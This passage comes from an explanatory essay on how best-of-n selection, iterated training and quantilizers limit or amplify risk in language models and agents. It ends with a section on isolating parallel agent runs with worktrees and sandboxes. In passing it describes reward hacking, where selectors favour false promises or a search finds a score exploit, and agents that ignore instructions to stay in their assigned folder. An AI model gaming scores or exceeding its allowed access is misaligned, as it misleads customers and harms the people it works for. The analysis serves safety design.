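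To save compute, they suggest selecting at only a few turns. This would also help with safety. If an agent selects among four candidates at three turns and takes plain draws at all the others, its cap is 64, the same as for the best of 64 whole runs. The developer could fix those turns in advance, perhaps at points where the agent usually decides on an approach.

### Choosing text block by block

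A language model can use the same method within a single reply. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes n versions of the next block of text, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues from there, so the score must work for unfinished text. Beirami and colleagues report that this method generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates.

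They prove that the KL divergence is at most the expected number of blocks multiplied by the term for one selection, log n − (n − 1)/n. The proof adds up the log likelihood ratios of the blocks to get that of the whole reply, and shows that the average for each block can't exceed the term for one selection. They add that the effective number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

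The cap grows exponentially too. If a reply has ten blocks and the model writes four versions of each, it writes as much text as it would for best-of-4 on whole replies, but the cap is 4¹⁰ instead of 4. The KL divergence is at most 6.36 nats, about the same as for best-of-1,575 on whole replies. A developer who inferred a cap of 1,575 from the KL divergence would underestimate the actual cap by a factor of more than 600.

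The shop might prefer to have the model write four complete replies. If false promises usually take only one sentence, selecting block by block may do no more harm than selecting whole replies. But block-by-block selection could make a misleading argument spread over several sentences much more likely, because the selector can favour each part in turn.

### Training on selected outputs, then selecting again

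Selection also compounds when developers train a model on its own best-of-n outputs and repeat the process. *BOND* uses this effect. If a first round of training reproduces best-of-8 exactly and a second round does the same with the new model, the result is best-of-64 from the original model.

M rounds of best-of-n, each choosing among the winners of the previous round, are equivalent to a single round of best-of-nᴹ. For example, if we divide 64 drafts into eight groups of eight, pick the best of each group, and then pick the best of the eight winners, we get the best of all 64. Each group's winner is at or below quantile u with probability u⁸. The final winner is at or below u only if all eight group winners are, which has probability (u⁸)⁸ = u⁶⁴.

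*BOND* uses this to avoid fixing a large n at the start. It repeatedly trains towards best-of-2 of an "anchor" model and updates the anchor as training goes on. Suppose the shop trained its model this way with perfect accuracy, and false promises always scored highest:

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent selection from the original model | Replies with a false promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.1% |
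| 3 | Best-of-8 | 0.8% |
| 6 | Best-of-64 | 6.2% |
| 10 | Best-of-1,024 | 64% |
| 13 | Best-of-8,192 | Practically 100% |

A developer who compared each new model only with the one before it would see no warning in the scores, because best-of-2 outscores a single draw from its own base two thirds of the time in both the first round and the thirteenth. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar danger in choosing a quantilizer's fraction. Adjusting the fraction seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

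Quantilizers also compound exactly. Applying a 0.1-quantilizer twice with the same proxy gives a 0.01-quantilizer, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. If the proxy changes between rounds, the caps still multiply, but the outcome may be much better. For example, after six rounds of best-of-2, a shop could train its reward model to detect false promises and use the next rounds to remove most of them.

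The developer may also have no clear way to count the rounds. *Faster WIND* (2024), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, notes that *BOND* can update its reference model with an exponential moving average, which gradually blends in the latest model.

Agents that build or change other AI systems raise a further problem. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or creates new agents. The same applies to best-of-n. The cap limits how likely the agent is to start a program that maximizes the score without restraint, but not what that program then does.

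### Writing new candidates in response to scores

Many systems show the model its earlier attempts and their scores, and ask it to do better. The later attempts don't come from the base distribution, so the cap of n no longer applies.

Suppose an exploit consists of ten particular words, each of which has a 1 percent chance of appearing in its place, and each correct word raises the score a little. Only one draft in 10²⁰ contains all ten, so best-of-1,000 would almost never find the exploit. But if the system keeps its best draft and rewrites one word at a time until the score rises, each word takes about 100 attempts, and the exploit is complete after about 1,000 drafts.

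A language model that can interpret its feedback might need far fewer. If it can infer from two or three scores that customers respond well to promises, it may include one in its next draft.

The final draft's cost still can't exceed the total cost of all the drafts. But each revised draft has its own expected cost, which may be much higher than the base's. A developer could measure how often revised drafts cause harm and add up the rates. Or the developer could treat a whole revision session as one draw, run n independent sessions, and choose the best result. The expected cost would then be at most n times that of a single session. This bound holds, but a session that searches for high scores may be a much less trustworthy base than a model that simply writes a reply.

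Developers also have practical reasons to prefer parallel attempts. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation*, the documentation for a tool that coordinates coding agents, contrasts them with retrying after each failure. Retries work for temporary errors, but on an ambiguous task they can compound the same wrong assumption. The cap of n also still holds for parallel attempts, as long as the agents can't see one another's work or scores.

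### Discarded runs that have already acted

The bound on expected cost assumes that only the selected output can do harm. This is true of draft replies, since a draft that nobody sends can't mislead a customer. But the assumption fails for an agent that sends emails, issues refunds or changes a database while it works, because discarding a run doesn't undo its effects.

If every run acts on the world and the harms add up, the expected total harm of n runs is exactly n times that of one run from the base, whichever run the selector chooses. Suppose one run in 1,000 deletes a customer's account. With ten runs, the shop can expect 0.01 deleted accounts per task, even if the selector uses a score that lets it reject every bad run. If the ten runs only drafted replies, the same score would remove nearly all the risk.

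A quantilizer as Taylor defined it doesn't have this problem, because it takes a single action and never tries out the alternatives. But a developer who approximates one by sampling real runs does. Picking at random from the best 10 of 100 runs normally caps the expected cost at 10 times the base's. If all 100 runs affect the world, their total expected cost is 100 times the base's. This method approximates a quantilizer more closely than best-of-10 does, but its total expected cost is then ten times as high.

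Often only some of a run's effects are permanent. Suppose an average run causes nine cents of harm in files the shop can throw away and one cent of harm outside them. With ten runs, the expected harm in the files the shop keeps is at most 90 cents, and a good score can bring it close to zero. The expected harm outside the files is ten cents regardless of the score. The shop can reduce this harm only by isolating the runs or making fewer of them.

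Turn-level selection avoids the problem because the agent carries out only the selected action, but it can raise the cap to nᵀ. Selecting whole runs keeps the cap at n but requires isolating the runs. For tasks that mainly involve changing files, isolated whole runs are probably safer. If the task requires messaging real people, the developer could have the agent write several complete plans, choose one, and carry it out without further selection.

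#### How developers isolate parallel runs

Current coding tools isolate parallel runs to some extent. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, has a command that gives the same task to several models at once. Each model works in its own "worktree", a separate copy of the project's files. A parent agent comments on the results, and the user picks one. The main copy stays unchanged until the user applies a result. Cursor recommends worktrees for risky changes, and for installing software and running tests without disturbing the user's current work.

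The candidates come from different models, so they have no single base distribution. The summing argument still bounds the expected cost of the chosen result by the sum of the models' expected costs. Adding one unreliable model to a group of reliable ones can therefore raise the bound a lot.

Bernstein's tool also starts several agents in separate worktrees. It scores each agent's work by whether the tests pass, whether the code meets style rules, how large the changes are and how a judging model rates it. It then merges only the winner's changes and deletes the other worktrees.

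Deleting a worktree removes its files, but doesn't undo an email the agent has sent or a change it has made to a shared database. A worktree is only a separate folder, so by itself it doesn't stop an agent from changing other files on the computer. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, Cursor handles this through prompting, with commands that emphatically instruct the model not to leave its assigned folder. The isolation therefore depends partly on the model following this instruction. An agent that ignores it can cause harm even in a run that the user later discards, and with n agents there are n chances for this to happen.

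A sandbox that blocks access to the rest of the computer and to the network gives stronger protection because it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, but it also prevents the agent from doing anything that needs that access. If the agent needs some access, for example to a payment system, the developer can use a test version of the service during the parallel runs and connect the real one only after selection. The selected work then affects real accounts once, and the other runs' attempted payments never take place.
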